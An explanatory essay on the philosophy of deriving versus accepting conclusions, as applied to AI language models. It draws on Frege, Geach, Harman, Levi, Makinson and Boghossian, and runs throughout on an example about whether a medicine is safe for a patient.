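# When an AI System Accepts a Conclusion It Has Derived

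## What is the difference between deriving a conclusion and accepting it?

A derivation is a sequence of steps that leads from premises to a conclusion. Accepting the conclusion also requires treating it as true, whether by believing it or by relying on it in later reasoning and action. People usually derive and accept a conclusion at once, so they rarely need to distinguish the two. AI systems have made the difference matter in practice. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set out premises, reason from them in ordinary sentences and state a conclusion. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about when, if ever, this makes it right to say that the system accepts, asserts or believes the conclusion.

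A user gives a system two sentences, "No medicine cleared by the kidneys is safe for Ana" and "Medicine M is cleared by the kidneys." The system writes, "Therefore M is not safe for Ana." The derivation is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But the system may have done any of four things in writing that conclusion.

When an AI system writes that M is unsafe for Ana, it may have reported only that this follows from the premises, as a student does in a logic exam, whether or not the premises are true. It may have reasoned under a supposition, starting from the premises without holding them true, as a pharmacist might when working out what to prescribe if Ana's next blood test came back bad. It may have been playing a part, such as a cautious doctor in a hospital drama the user asked for. Or it may have settled that M is unsafe for Ana, until something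 reopens the question. The words are the same in each case. If Ana's carer reads them and throws M away, the carer has assumed that the system settled the question.

### Thinking, judging and asserting

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a distinction between thinking a thought and judging it true, which separates these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes Frege's view that a person can do the first without the second. A thought here is a content that is true or false, such as that M is unsafe for Ana. Judgement is the step from thinking the thought to acknowledging its truth, and an assertion is the outward sign of a judgement. Someone who wonders whether M is unsafe has the thought but has not yet made a judgement. If she then makes up her mind but tells no one, she has made a judgement without asserting it.

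A person can also utter a sentence without judging it to be true. *Frege's Point* (2010), a blog post on a short essay that Frege probably wrote in 1915, retells his example of an actor speaking a line in a play. Frege concluded that assertion depends on the force with which a speaker utters a sentence, and that the word "true" does not supply that force. An actor who says "M is unsafe" or "It is true that M is unsafe" on stage asserts neither. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a technician testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining" and asserts nothing, even though it is raining outside.

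On this scheme, neither supposing nor acting involves judging that M is unsafe. Reporting is a less obvious case, because the reporter may well judge that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is a different thought.

The British philosopher Peter Geach made the underlying point about language general. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, called it "the Frege point": the same proposition can occur now asserted, now unasserted, without any change in its content. Ordinary argument depends on this. In "if p, then q; p; therefore q", the letter p first stands inside an "if" clause, where nobody asserts it, and then stands alone, where somebody does. Were its meaning to shift between the two places, the argument would trade on an ambiguity and prove nothing. Geach suggested that logicians could profitably follow Frege and write an explicit assertion sign, ⊢, wherever a speaker asserts something.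 Let A and B be the two premises about Ana's medicines and C the conclusion. A system that only reports what follows has written

⊢ (if A and B, then C)

while a system that argues from the premises to the conclusion has written

⊢ A; ⊢ B; therefore ⊢ C.

In the upper line, a single sign applies to the whole conditional, so C is not asserted on its own. The two lines are also mistaken in different circumstances. Suppose Ana turns out to tolerate several medicines that the kidneys clear, so A is false. This does not affect whether the conditional is true, and a system that wrote only the conditional has nothing to take back. A system that asserted A has made a mistake, and its argument no longer gives any reason to think that M is unsafe. A doctor who rejected A from the start could still have accepted the conditional.

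Supposition is another way to reach the same conditional. In the proof systems that logicians teach, one assumes A and B, derives C, and then discharges the assumptions to conclude "if A and B, then C", which depends on no assumptions. Before that last step, however, "M is not safe for Ana" appears on its own line without an "if". Geach noticed a similar problem in speech, where a listener who misses the "if" may take the rest of the clause for an assertion, and the speaker has to protest, like Alice, "I only said 'if.'" In a long piece of machine reasoning, "suppose" may appear forty lines above "therefore", and a reader who copies only the last line leaves out the supposition.

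According to Geach, apart from some special phrases, no expression in ordinary language regularly shows that a sentence is being asserted. Readers can only presume that a nonfiction writer means a sentence as an assertion when it stands by itself between full stops, and circumstances can overturn that presumption. "Therefore M is not safe for Ana" meets that condition. Whether the presumption extends to sentences that a machine composed depends on what asserting requires, and theories of assertion differ on that.

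Some phrases, such as "the fact that", assert what follows them even inside a question. Someone who asks "Does Ana know about the fact that M is unsafe for her?" has asserted that M is unsafe for her, and putting "if" in front of the phrase does not cancel the assertion. So if a system derives C and then writes "given the fact that M is unsafe, try another drug", that is stronger evidence of commitment than a bare "therefore". It is not conclusive, since a scriptwriter can also use "the fact that" in a character's lines without being committed to what follows.

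Geach also warned that putting forward a negative sentence is different from rejecting the positive one. This applies to the conclusion about M, since "M is not safe" can occur inside a supposition like any other sentence. He argued too that believing has no polar opposite, only contrary things to believe. A system that has not accepted that M is unsafe has not thereby accepted that M is safe, and it may have no view at all.

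### Belief and acceptance

A judgement is a momentary act, while a belief is usually a standing state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous and still thinks so when ties are not on his mind. Whichever theory of belief is right, people often rely on claims they do not believe.

A lawyer who doubts her client's innocence still reasons from it in court. If he is innocent, he was not at the scene, so the eyewitness must be mistaken, so she should ask about the street lighting. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used a similar case, defined accepting a claim p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". The policy, as Engel (1998) quotes him in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, is to use p as a premise when deciding how to act or what to conclude in a given setting,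 and it does not require feeling that p is true.

Engel lists six ways in which acceptance in this sense differs from belief, and the lawyer's case illustrates most of them. She chose to accept her client's innocence, whereas nobody can believe at will. Her acceptance aims at success in the trial rather than at truth, as belief does, so her reasons need not be evidence. What she accepts has to cohere with her other working premises, but not with everything else she thinks about the case. Acceptance also depends on context. Soter writes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that a lawyer might accept a client's innocence in the courtroom "but not at brunch with her friends". Finally, acceptance is all or nothing, so the lawyer may think it only 30 per cent likely that her client is innocent and still argue fully for innocence.

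The lawyer does more than suppose her premise. She calls witnesses and advises her client based on it, and she will go on doing so until the trial ends. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that acceptance relative to a context is neither belief nor mere supposition or pretence. In an example of Bratman's that Engel retells, a woman planning to build a house collects estimates from plumbers and carpenters, accepts the highest of them, and works out from that whether she can afford to begin. She does not believe the house will cost that much, and if she were offered a bet on the final bill, she would reason from a different figure.

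A person can also believe something without accepting it. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but still not take that for granted until she has tested it, because a fall could injure her badly.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses "accept" more broadly. In *Common Ground* (2002), he says that to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, temporarily ignoring the possibility that it is false. Belief is then the most basic kind of acceptance. Other kinds include presuming innocence for the sake of fairness, simplifying in an inquiry, and granting a point for the sake of argument. This definition captures what these attitudes have in common, but it groups the supposing pharmacist with the lawyer, and the difference between them matters a great deal for AI systems. In Cohen's and Bratman's narrower sense, acceptance is a policy of using a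 claim as a premise in reasoning and action, with or without believing it. The everyday question "Does the system accept that M is unsafe?" usually conflates acceptance with belief.

Acceptance and belief can differ in Ana's case too. A hospital's prescribing assistant might steer every prescription for Ana away from M although the evidence makes it only 20 per cent likely that M would harm her. That would be sensible if other drugs work nearly as well. An observer who saw only the prescriptions could conclude that the assistant treats M as unsafe for the purpose of prescribing, but would learn little about whether it believes M is unsafe. Asking it for a probability would test that belief, as the bet does in the house example.

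Engel and Soter both treat acceptance as voluntary, which is hard to apply to a computer program because it is far from obvious what would count as the program choosing a premise. The pattern of use they describe does carry over, since a program can also use a claim as a premise in one setting and not in another. Soter argues that when people accept something they do not believe, they keep the contrary belief from having its normal effects on reasoning and action. Researchers could therefore check whether a system that merely goes along with a premise has an opposing opinion that the premise has temporarily displaced, or had no opinion on the matter.

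An automated theorem prover, a program that applies formal rules of inference to the axioms its user enters, is the clearest example of derivation without obvious acceptance. Given the two premises about Ana, it will derive that M is unsafe for her. If the first premise is replaced with "Every medicine cleared by the kidneys is safe for Ana", it will derive the opposite just as reliably. Nothing in the program indicates which conclusion is true. A prover does build later steps on earlier ones, which could count as a policy about premises on a generous reading of Cohen's definition, but that policy covers only the current proof, and the prover does nothing about Ana's prescriptions. AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved, but skill at deriving does not by itself extend the policy beyond the proof.

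### How a language model produces its answer

Language models are harder to classify than theorem provers. They take their premises from a user, as a prover does, but they also draw on the vast amount of text they were trained on.

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units whose connections each carry a number, called a weight. Training consists in adjusting these weights, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, including the user's premises, any instructions and whatever the model has written so far. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the model computes from this context a probability for each possible next token,

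P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The software around the network picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the computation again. Researchers call this pick sampling. Suppose that after "Therefore M is" a model gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" a probability of 0.1. About one run in ten will then pick "safe" and so begin the opposite conclusion, even though the premises and weights are the same.

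In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of websites, books and computer code. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the sentences about Ana, it might continue them as a logic textbook or as a novel, and "therefore" occurs in both. Post-training then adapts the model using example conversations and human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model's text now looks like a direct answer from a conscientious adviser, which is largely why people read its "therefore" as an assertion.

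Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Every token joins the context, so each written step can influence the ones after it, but experimenters have to test whether a particular answer depended on those steps.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its units compute as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to read off some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true or which answer the model will give. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Millière and Buckner stress, not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information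 about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to subjects.

The fact that a language model predicts the next word does not show that it cannot accept a conclusion. Inferring that it cannot is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. The inference also ignores post-training. The model's fixed weights are a better reason for caution. A doctor who judges on Monday that M is unsafe for Ana will normally still think so on Thursday. When a language model writes the same conclusion, its weights do not change. The conclusion stays in the context of that conversation, where it can affect everything the model writes next. The next conversation begins with no information about Ana unless other software saves the conclusion and supplies it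 again.

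## Must a system that accepts the premises accept what follows from them?

A system that derives a conclusion from premises it accepts can reasonably reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Suppose the system accepts both premises about Ana, the general rule about medicines the kidneys clear (A) and the claim that M is one of them (B), and works out that M is unsafe for her (C). Suppose Ana's records also show that she has taken M every day for two years without harm. A sensible doctor would go back to the premises. Perhaps the general rule is too broad, or perhaps the liver clears M. The derivation is still valid, and the doctor learns from it that she was wrong about A or B.

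The American philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished implication, a relation between claims that holds whatever anyone thinks of them, from inference, a change in what somebody believes. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) describes reasoning as "a procedure for revising one's beliefs", and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. The principle that p and "if p, then q" together imply q has no exceptions, but the advice to believe q whenever one believes both premises has many, because q may be absurd in light of everything else one believes.

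A person who finds that her beliefs conflict may not yet have the time or ability to work out the best repair. Harman thinks she should then, at least sometimes, put up with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated, and that most people should treat many paradoxical arguments this way. A prescribing assistant could do the same by recording that the rule and Ana's history conflict, and relying on neither until a pharmacist has reviewed the conflict.

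So an observer can know that a system held both premises at the start, and can read its whole derivation, without knowing whether it accepts C. The system may have derived C to test A, then dropped A because of the result.

Harman's other reason for distinguishing implication from inference is that inferring everything our beliefs imply would clutter our minds. For example, A implies that either A is true or pigs can fly, which is a useless conclusion. A finite mind that stored as many consequences of its beliefs as it could would have no room for anything else. Similarly, a language model that wrote out every trivial consequence of A and B would fill its limited context before it reached anything useful about Ana.

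### What a reasoner accepts and what it is committed to

A set of claims is closed under logical consequence if it contains everything that follows from its members. The principle of closure applies this idea to reasoners, and it has very different versions. In one version, whoever accepts some claims in fact accepts everything that follows from them. In another, they ought to accept it. In a third, they are committed to the consequences, whether or not they have noticed them.

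Closure is false of any real reasoner. Formal models of belief usually assume it anyway because it simplifies the mathematics, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls it "clearly an unrealistic idealization". Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh 2007) gives a standard illustration: if knowledge were closed, anyone who knew Peano's axioms, a short list of basic principles about the whole numbers, would know every theorem that follows from them. There are infinitely many such theorems, and some may have no proof shorter than the number of protons in the visible universe, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*. Faster computers would let a system reach more of these theorems,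 but never all of them.

Harman reduces the problem by allowing for implicit beliefs. People believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, although few have thought about it, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it. Similarly, a system with A and B in its context might implicitly accept that M is unsafe before it has written anything. This helps only where the implication is obvious. Accepting the axioms of arithmetic doesn't make someone implicitly believe a theorem whose proof takes four hundred pages.

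Isaac Levi defended the version about commitment. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, imagines that Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he has not worked this out. Working it out brings him closer to fulfilling his commitments but does not change them. Poor memory, limited computing capacity or emotional disturbance may prevent him from fulfilling them, but according to Levi he still has them, in the sense that he is obliged to take steps to do better.

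On this account, a system that accepts A and B is already committed to C, so writing the conclusion adds no commitment. Levi's view is compatible with Harman's, since the commitment to C lasts only as long as the system keeps both premises. The system changes its commitments if it gives up A because of Ana's history, but fails to meet them if it keeps A and B and doesn't notice C.

The philosopher Erik Olsson argues in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment to believe something makes one at least more likely to believe it. Researchers can test this in a language model by measuring how well its answers fit together. Levi's obligation to improve is harder to apply to a model, because a model whose weights stay fixed cannot train itself to draw the consequences it missed, although its developers can train it to do so.

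### What a reasoner ought to accept

The remaining version of closure, that a reasoner ought to accept what follows, needs to be stated more carefully. The philosopher John MacFarlane uses the term "bridge principle" for any general principle that connects logical consequence with what people ought to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he builds these principles by making three choices. The principle can state an obligation, a permission or only a reason. It can concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it. The word "ought" (or "may", or "has reason to") can go in three places. These choices give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles.

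The position of "ought" matters most for Ana's case. With "accept" in place of "believe", the options are these:

- If the system accepts A and B, then it ought to accept C.
- The system ought to see to it that, if it accepts A and B, it accepts C.
- If the system ought to accept A and B, then it ought to accept C.

Harman's examples refute the top version, which philosophers call narrow-scope. A system that accepts A and B and then reads Ana's history ought to reconsider, but this principle obliges it to accept C. The British philosopher John Broome noticed that, because every claim implies itself, the narrow-scope principle also means that anyone who believes something ought to believe it. For example, a system that accepted B only because a user mistyped a drug's name would be obliged to accept B.

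The wide-scope version avoids both problems. It rules out accepting A and B without accepting C, so a system can comply by accepting C or by dropping a premise. But it does not settle which to do, and a system would comply even if it dropped a well-supported premise simply because that was the easiest repair. The philosopher Niko Kolodny concludes from such cases that there is no separate duty to be consistent. He argues that someone with contradictory beliefs goes wrong by holding at least one that the evidence doesn't support. Broome replies that this assumes the evidence never leaves someone free to hold either of two contradictory beliefs, which not everyone accepts. Even so, Kolodny is right that the choice between accepting C and giving up A has to rest on Ana's records, not on logic.

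The bottom version applies only to premises the system ought to accept. It therefore avoids Broome's problem, but it does not apply to a system that holds its premises for bad reasons.

All three versions still require a system to accept far too much, since A and B have endless useless consequences and some that nobody could find. A more modest principle requires only that the system not reject C, which it can manage by having no view on C, and covers only implications the system knows about. Under this principle, a system that knows that A and B imply C ought not to accept A and B while rejecting C. A system violates it by stating both premises, deriving C and then recommending M to Ana as safe, but not if it has never considered C.

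### How doubt accumulates

Even the modest principle runs into trouble when the premises are uncertain, as premises about medicines always are. Suppose the system gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.95, and accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.90. Both premises pass. The conclusion C can be false only if A or B is false, and the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.10 + 0.05. Therefore

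P(C) ≥ 1 − (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.85.

The system accepts both premises and knows that they imply C, but C's probability may still be below the threshold. It may also reach the threshold, since 0.85 is only a minimum. M could be unsafe for another reason, such as an allergy, and that would make C more probable. The probability is exactly 0.85 only if A and B are never false together and M is safe whenever either is false.

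The same reasoning works for any number of premises. If A₁, …, Aₙ together imply C, then

P(C) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

The conclusion's uncertainty is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Ten premises at 0.95 guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. If the ten are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, still far below the threshold. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the probability that all are true, if they are independent, is about 0.36.

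Whatever follows from a single claim is at least as probable as that claim, so a system that accepts claims that are probable enough can safely accept anything that follows from any one of them. Difficulties arise only when it combines several claims.

The American philosopher Hartry Field proposes a bridge principle that requires a reasoner's degrees of belief to satisfy the inequality. Like the wide-scope principle, it can lead a reasoner to revise the premises. Suppose Ana's two years on M lead the system to assign a probability of 0.98 to M being safe for her, and so 0.02 to C. The probabilities of A and B can then add up to no more than 1.02. If the system keeps B at 0.95, it has to lower A from 0.90 to 0.07 or less.

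Acceptance in Cohen's and Bratman's narrower sense is a matter of policy. Someone who accepts claims this way, like the lawyer in court, sets their uncertainty aside for the purpose at hand and can use what follows as freely as the premises. The uncertainty matters again when someone uses a conclusion outside that setting. A hospital assistant might accept ten claims, each with a probability of 0.95, while it drafts a treatment plan, and treat everything that follows from them as fixed. Whoever then acts on the plan may be relying on a conclusion with a probability of only 0.5.

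### The preface and the lottery

David Makinson turned the accumulation of doubt into a paradox about belief. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. He has written other books, and readers found mistakes in them, so he also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. If the statements are s₁, …, sₙ, he believes each of them and also believes

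not (s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ).

A writer who believes every statement in his book, but also believes the preface's admission that some of them are false, knows that his beliefs cannot all be true. Yet he seems perfectly rational. One of Makinson's examples of such a preface comes from a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. The writer's modesty is reasonable because if a book contains 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.05.

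The writer also breaks the modest bridge principle. He accepts all his statements and knows that together they imply that the book contains no errors, but he rejects that conclusion.

Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, reached a similar result with a lottery. Suppose that exactly one of a million tickets will win. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. Anyone who accepts this of every ticket and combines these claims must accept that no ticket will win, although it is certain that one will. Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction at any threshold below 1. The lottery is the worst case for the inequality above. Only one ticket can win, so the probability that at least one of the claims is false equals the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, which is exactly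 1.

Kyburg concluded that we should give up conjunction, the rule that whoever reasonably accepts two claims must also accept, or be committed to accepting, both together. A system could then accept each of ten findings about Ana without accepting that all ten are correct. Giving up the rule would be a serious loss, because most arguments combine premises, including the two-premise argument about M. Some philosophers therefore restrict the rule without abandoning it. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partially rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule and sets out criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. Another option is to weaken "ought" to "has reason to". The writer then has some reason to believe that his whole book is correct, but his record of past mistakes outweighs that reason.

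Field's principle avoids both paradoxes by using degrees of belief. The writer can be nearly certain of each statement and also nearly certain that at least one is false. Harman objects that finite creatures cannot in general reason this way, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. Giving a probability to every combination of thirty yes-or-no claims takes more than a billion numbers. This objection counts less against Field's inequality, which requires only adding up the doubts about the premises. However, the inequality gives only a minimum for the conclusion's probability.

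Other philosophers keep closure but accept a different difficulty. In his 1965 paper, Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the writer's beliefs is rational while the whole set is not. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the writer must change some of his beliefs to have a rational set. MacFarlane accepts an unavoidable conflict between duties. The writer ought to believe what follows from his statements and also ought to believe that he has made mistakes, so he will fail in one duty or the other through no fault of his own.

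Levi sets out his disagreement with Kyburg over closure in *Deductive closure* (2012). He denies that a high probability is enough for full belief. To fully believe a claim is to rule out any serious possibility that it is false, which requires a probability of 1 and something more. A lottery ticket holder who thinks he might win does not fully believe that he will lose. When all the premises have a probability of 1, their combined uncertainty is zero, so accepting what follows from them adds no risk of error. On Olsson's account of Levi, someone can be certain of a claim now and still acknowledge that new evidence may later make her give it up.

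Levi's standard suits a mathematician who takes the axioms as settled. It suits medicine much less well, because a careful system would rarely rule out all possibility of error about a patient, and so would fully believe very little about Ana. An account that lets a system accept claims with a probability of 0.90 or 0.95 covers far more of what people ask AI systems about, but it has to restrict closure. Both sides agree about the arithmetic, so someone who knows only that a system gave each of ten findings a probability of 0.95 should not treat all ten together as settled, whatever the system's attitude to each one is called.

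### Long derivations and computer-checked proofs

Valid steps add no doubt, so these formulas guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.85 whether the derivation from A and B takes one step or a thousand. Long reasoning by a language model is riskier because the model often brings in new premises, such as "drugs of this class rarely build up in the blood", and each has its own uncertainty. The model may also make mistakes. If each step in a hundred-step derivation has a 0.99 probability of being valid, and mistakes are independent, the probability that all the steps are valid is about 0.37.

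That figure is only an illustration. Mistakes are often not independent, since a model that misreads a term on line 3 is likely to misread it again on line 30. A model that rereads its work may also catch some of its mistakes. An invalid step means the derivation no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Still, whether a system should accept its conclusion depends as much on the number of unchecked steps as on the quality of the premises.

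A proof checker, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, removes most of the doubt about the steps. A person or an AI system writes the premises, definitions and every step in that language. The program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The part of the program that does this can be small enough for people to inspect closely. If a thousand-step proof passes, a reader no longer needs to account for a small chance of error at each step.

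Like a theorem prover, the checker does not test whether the premises are true, and it would approve the derivation of C even if the liver clears M. If A has a probability of 0.90 and B of 0.95, the checked proof guarantees only that C has a probability of at least 0.85. The check by itself justifies asserting only the conditional, "if A and B, then C". The translation may also be wrong, because the formal version of A may not match what the doctor meant by "safe". These doubts are usually small in mathematics, since most mathematicians accept the axioms and the main thing left to confirm is that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In medicine, most of the doubt is about the premises.

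A checked proof can also give someone reason to doubt its premises. Before the steps were checked, a doctor who knew that Ana had taken M safely for two years could suppose that the system had made a mistake in deriving C. Once the checker has approved every step, the doctor has to look for the mistake in A or B.

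## What makes the step from premises to conclusion an inference by the system?

A system infers a conclusion when it comes to accept it on the strength of the premises, though philosophers disagree about what "on the strength of" requires. A proof checker can confirm that C follows from A and B, but not that a system came to accept C because of A and B. For example, a prescribing assistant might accept both premises about Ana's medicines, but accept that M is unsafe for her only because a pharmacist typed a warning into her record. The assistant then accepts every line of a valid derivation without having inferred the conclusion from the premises.

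The simplest proposal is that accepting the premises must cause the thinker to accept the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Boghossian thinks this is not enough, and in *What is inference?* (2012) he borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man believes he sees Aline, and this makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, so he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

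Boghossian argues that one judgement can directly cause another without the thinker inferring the second from the first. His example is a habitual depressive who, whenever he judges that he is having fun, immediately judges that there is so much suffering in the world. The first judgement causes the second with nothing in between, but he doesn't infer the second from it.

### The taking condition

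Boghossian adapts his answer from Frege, who defined inferring as making a judgement because one is aware of other truths as justifying it. Boghossian requires only that the thinker judge the premises to be true, since people also infer from falsehoods. He also replaces "aware" with "take", because being aware of a justification implies that there is one, which would make it impossible to reason badly. Under the resulting "taking condition", a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

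The condition that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion would explain several facts about reasoning. A mathematician should worry on learning that one of her inferences is not deductively valid, but a scientist need not worry if his premises still make his conclusion probable. Boghossian thinks the two differ in how they take their premises to bear on their conclusions. The condition would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, since an ordinary person can't take those axioms to support the theorem without a proof. Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does with the aim of working out what her other beliefs support.

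Taking A and B to support C may not require believing that they support it. In one of Boghossian's examples, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. A small child can reason like this, probably without having the concept of one proposition supporting another.

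The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts the demanding requirement that a system must be able to check its own thinking in order to reason. He concludes that a simple robot cannot reason if it has no attitudes about propositions themselves, such as the belief that two of them are inconsistent, because it then cannot check its thinking. Language models are harder to exclude on this ground, since they often write that two claims are inconsistent and then revise an answer, although this doesn't show that they believe what they write.

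### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 that raises a deeper problem. The Tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple geometrical argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept also that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise adds this to the list of premises and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. With Ana's premises, the list would grow like this:

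L₁: If A and B, then C.

L₂: If A and B and L₁, then C.

L₃: If A and B and L₁ and L₂, then C.

The Tortoise can accept every new line and still not accept C. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion without adding another premise. Likewise, a programmer who adds L₁ to a hospital database gives the program one more sentence, but the program still has to move from its sentences to C.

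Carroll's regress threatens the taking condition if taking is a belief. If the thinker's belief that A and B support C is one of her premises, she needs a further belief that this larger set of premises supports C, and so on without end. If it is only a background belief, a defender of the condition has to explain how background beliefs differ from premises. The obvious explanation, that a conclusion rests on its premises and not on background beliefs, relies on the relation that a theory of inference is supposed to explain.

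One of several proposals Boghossian considers is that a woman takes A and B to support C if she would cite them when asked why she believes C. He replies that her answer may be very good evidence of what her reasons were but cannot make them her reasons, because a reason must have had its effect when she formed the belief. This objection matters for language models, which readily supply reasons when asked. It is also why experimenters test separately whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer.

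Alternatively, taking the premises to support the conclusion might consist in following a rule. Someone who has resolved to answer every email immediately treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. But to follow that rule, they seem to need to know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that they should reply now. Inference would then require following a rule, which would itself require inference.

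Boghossian does not think that a disposition to move from A and B to C explains what it is to follow a rule of inference. People have the disposition because they follow the rule, so following the rule cannot consist in having the disposition. In 2012 he concluded that following a rule is a basic notion that nobody can analyse in other terms.

Boghossian later became more optimistic. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) separates two regresses. One arises if a thinker comes to take A and B to support C by inference, because that inference would require an earlier taking. Boghossian answers that in basic cases the thinker has an intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true. She doesn't infer the intuition from anything, so the regress doesn't start.

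The other regress concerns how the taking leads the thinker to the conclusion. Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls his strokes, so he doesn't need to work out each one. Boghossian says the taking is tacit in quick everyday inferences. Similarly, a person who learned the steps for unlocking a phone still follows them after she has stopped thinking about them.

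### The case against the condition

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Declan Smithies says he thinks the tennis example fails. The player hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left. Smithies points out that this belief and the player's conditional intention together produce an intention to hit a backhand now, and that this step has the form of an inference. The step happens too fast for conscious thought, but people also infer unconsciously. For example, someone can go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride.

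Smithies also denies that taking separates inference from association. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this triggers, by association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is the King of Spain. But the same associative process might instead have produced the belief that the world is full of suffering. He would then have taken his premise to support his conclusion and believed the conclusion as a result, still without inferring it. He lacks the right kind of causal connection, and Boghossian admits that the taking condition does not specify what kind that is.

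In *Against the Taking Condition*, Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way (2016) go through the arguments for the condition and find a rival explanation for each. For example, it would be very odd to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but my horoscope doesn't support that." A defender of the condition can say that the speaker has contradictory beliefs about whether the horoscope supports the conclusion. But McHugh and Way point out that the speaker is irrational by her own lights, which is enough to explain the oddity. It would be just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Nobody explains this by claiming that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it, because then having one belief would require having infinitely many.

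They treat Fermat's theorem similarly. Ordinary people can't see without a proof that the axioms support the theorem, and whatever prevents them from seeing this probably also prevents them from inferring the theorem directly.

McHugh and Way keep a weaker condition, that someone who infers C from A and B is committed to A and B supporting C. This means she would be irrational to draw the conclusion while denying that they support it or suspending judgement about whether they do. As with Levi's commitments, she can have this commitment without ever having thought about it. Researchers can also look for violations in a language model by asking it, right after it writes "therefore M is not safe for Ana", whether the premises support that conclusion.

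The critics have the stronger argument. Toddlers who hear the front door and say "Dada!" seem to know who has come home, and Smithies is right that the natural explanation is that they inferred it. But dropping the condition doesn't explain what kind of causal connection between premises and conclusion makes the step an inference, and Smithies doubts that anyone can define inference in more basic terms.

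### Rules built into the mind

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that cognitive science can supply the missing connection. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, describe a basic kind of inference that requires neither consciousness nor any thought about support. A transition from one mental state to another is a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

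- Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts arranged in a structure, like the words of a sentence.
- A rule built into the system's architecture leads from the first state to the second because of how their parts are arranged.
- No other factor intervenes to produce the transition.

The top condition relies on the difference between representations that have a correct division into parts and those that don't. The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" divides correctly into words, and cutting it elsewhere leaves meaningless fragments such as "nas a". A picture of a banana has no correct division, since any piece of it still shows part of the scene.

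The rule also has to be a logical one, which applies whatever the sentences are about. The argument about Ana has the form

No F is G; x is F; therefore x is not G.

A mind with this rule could apply it to gloves or planets as well as to medicines. But a hospital program that has a fixed routine for moving from "cleared by the kidneys" to "unsafe for Ana" would follow a rule about medicines, not a logical rule, so it would not be inferring in this sense.

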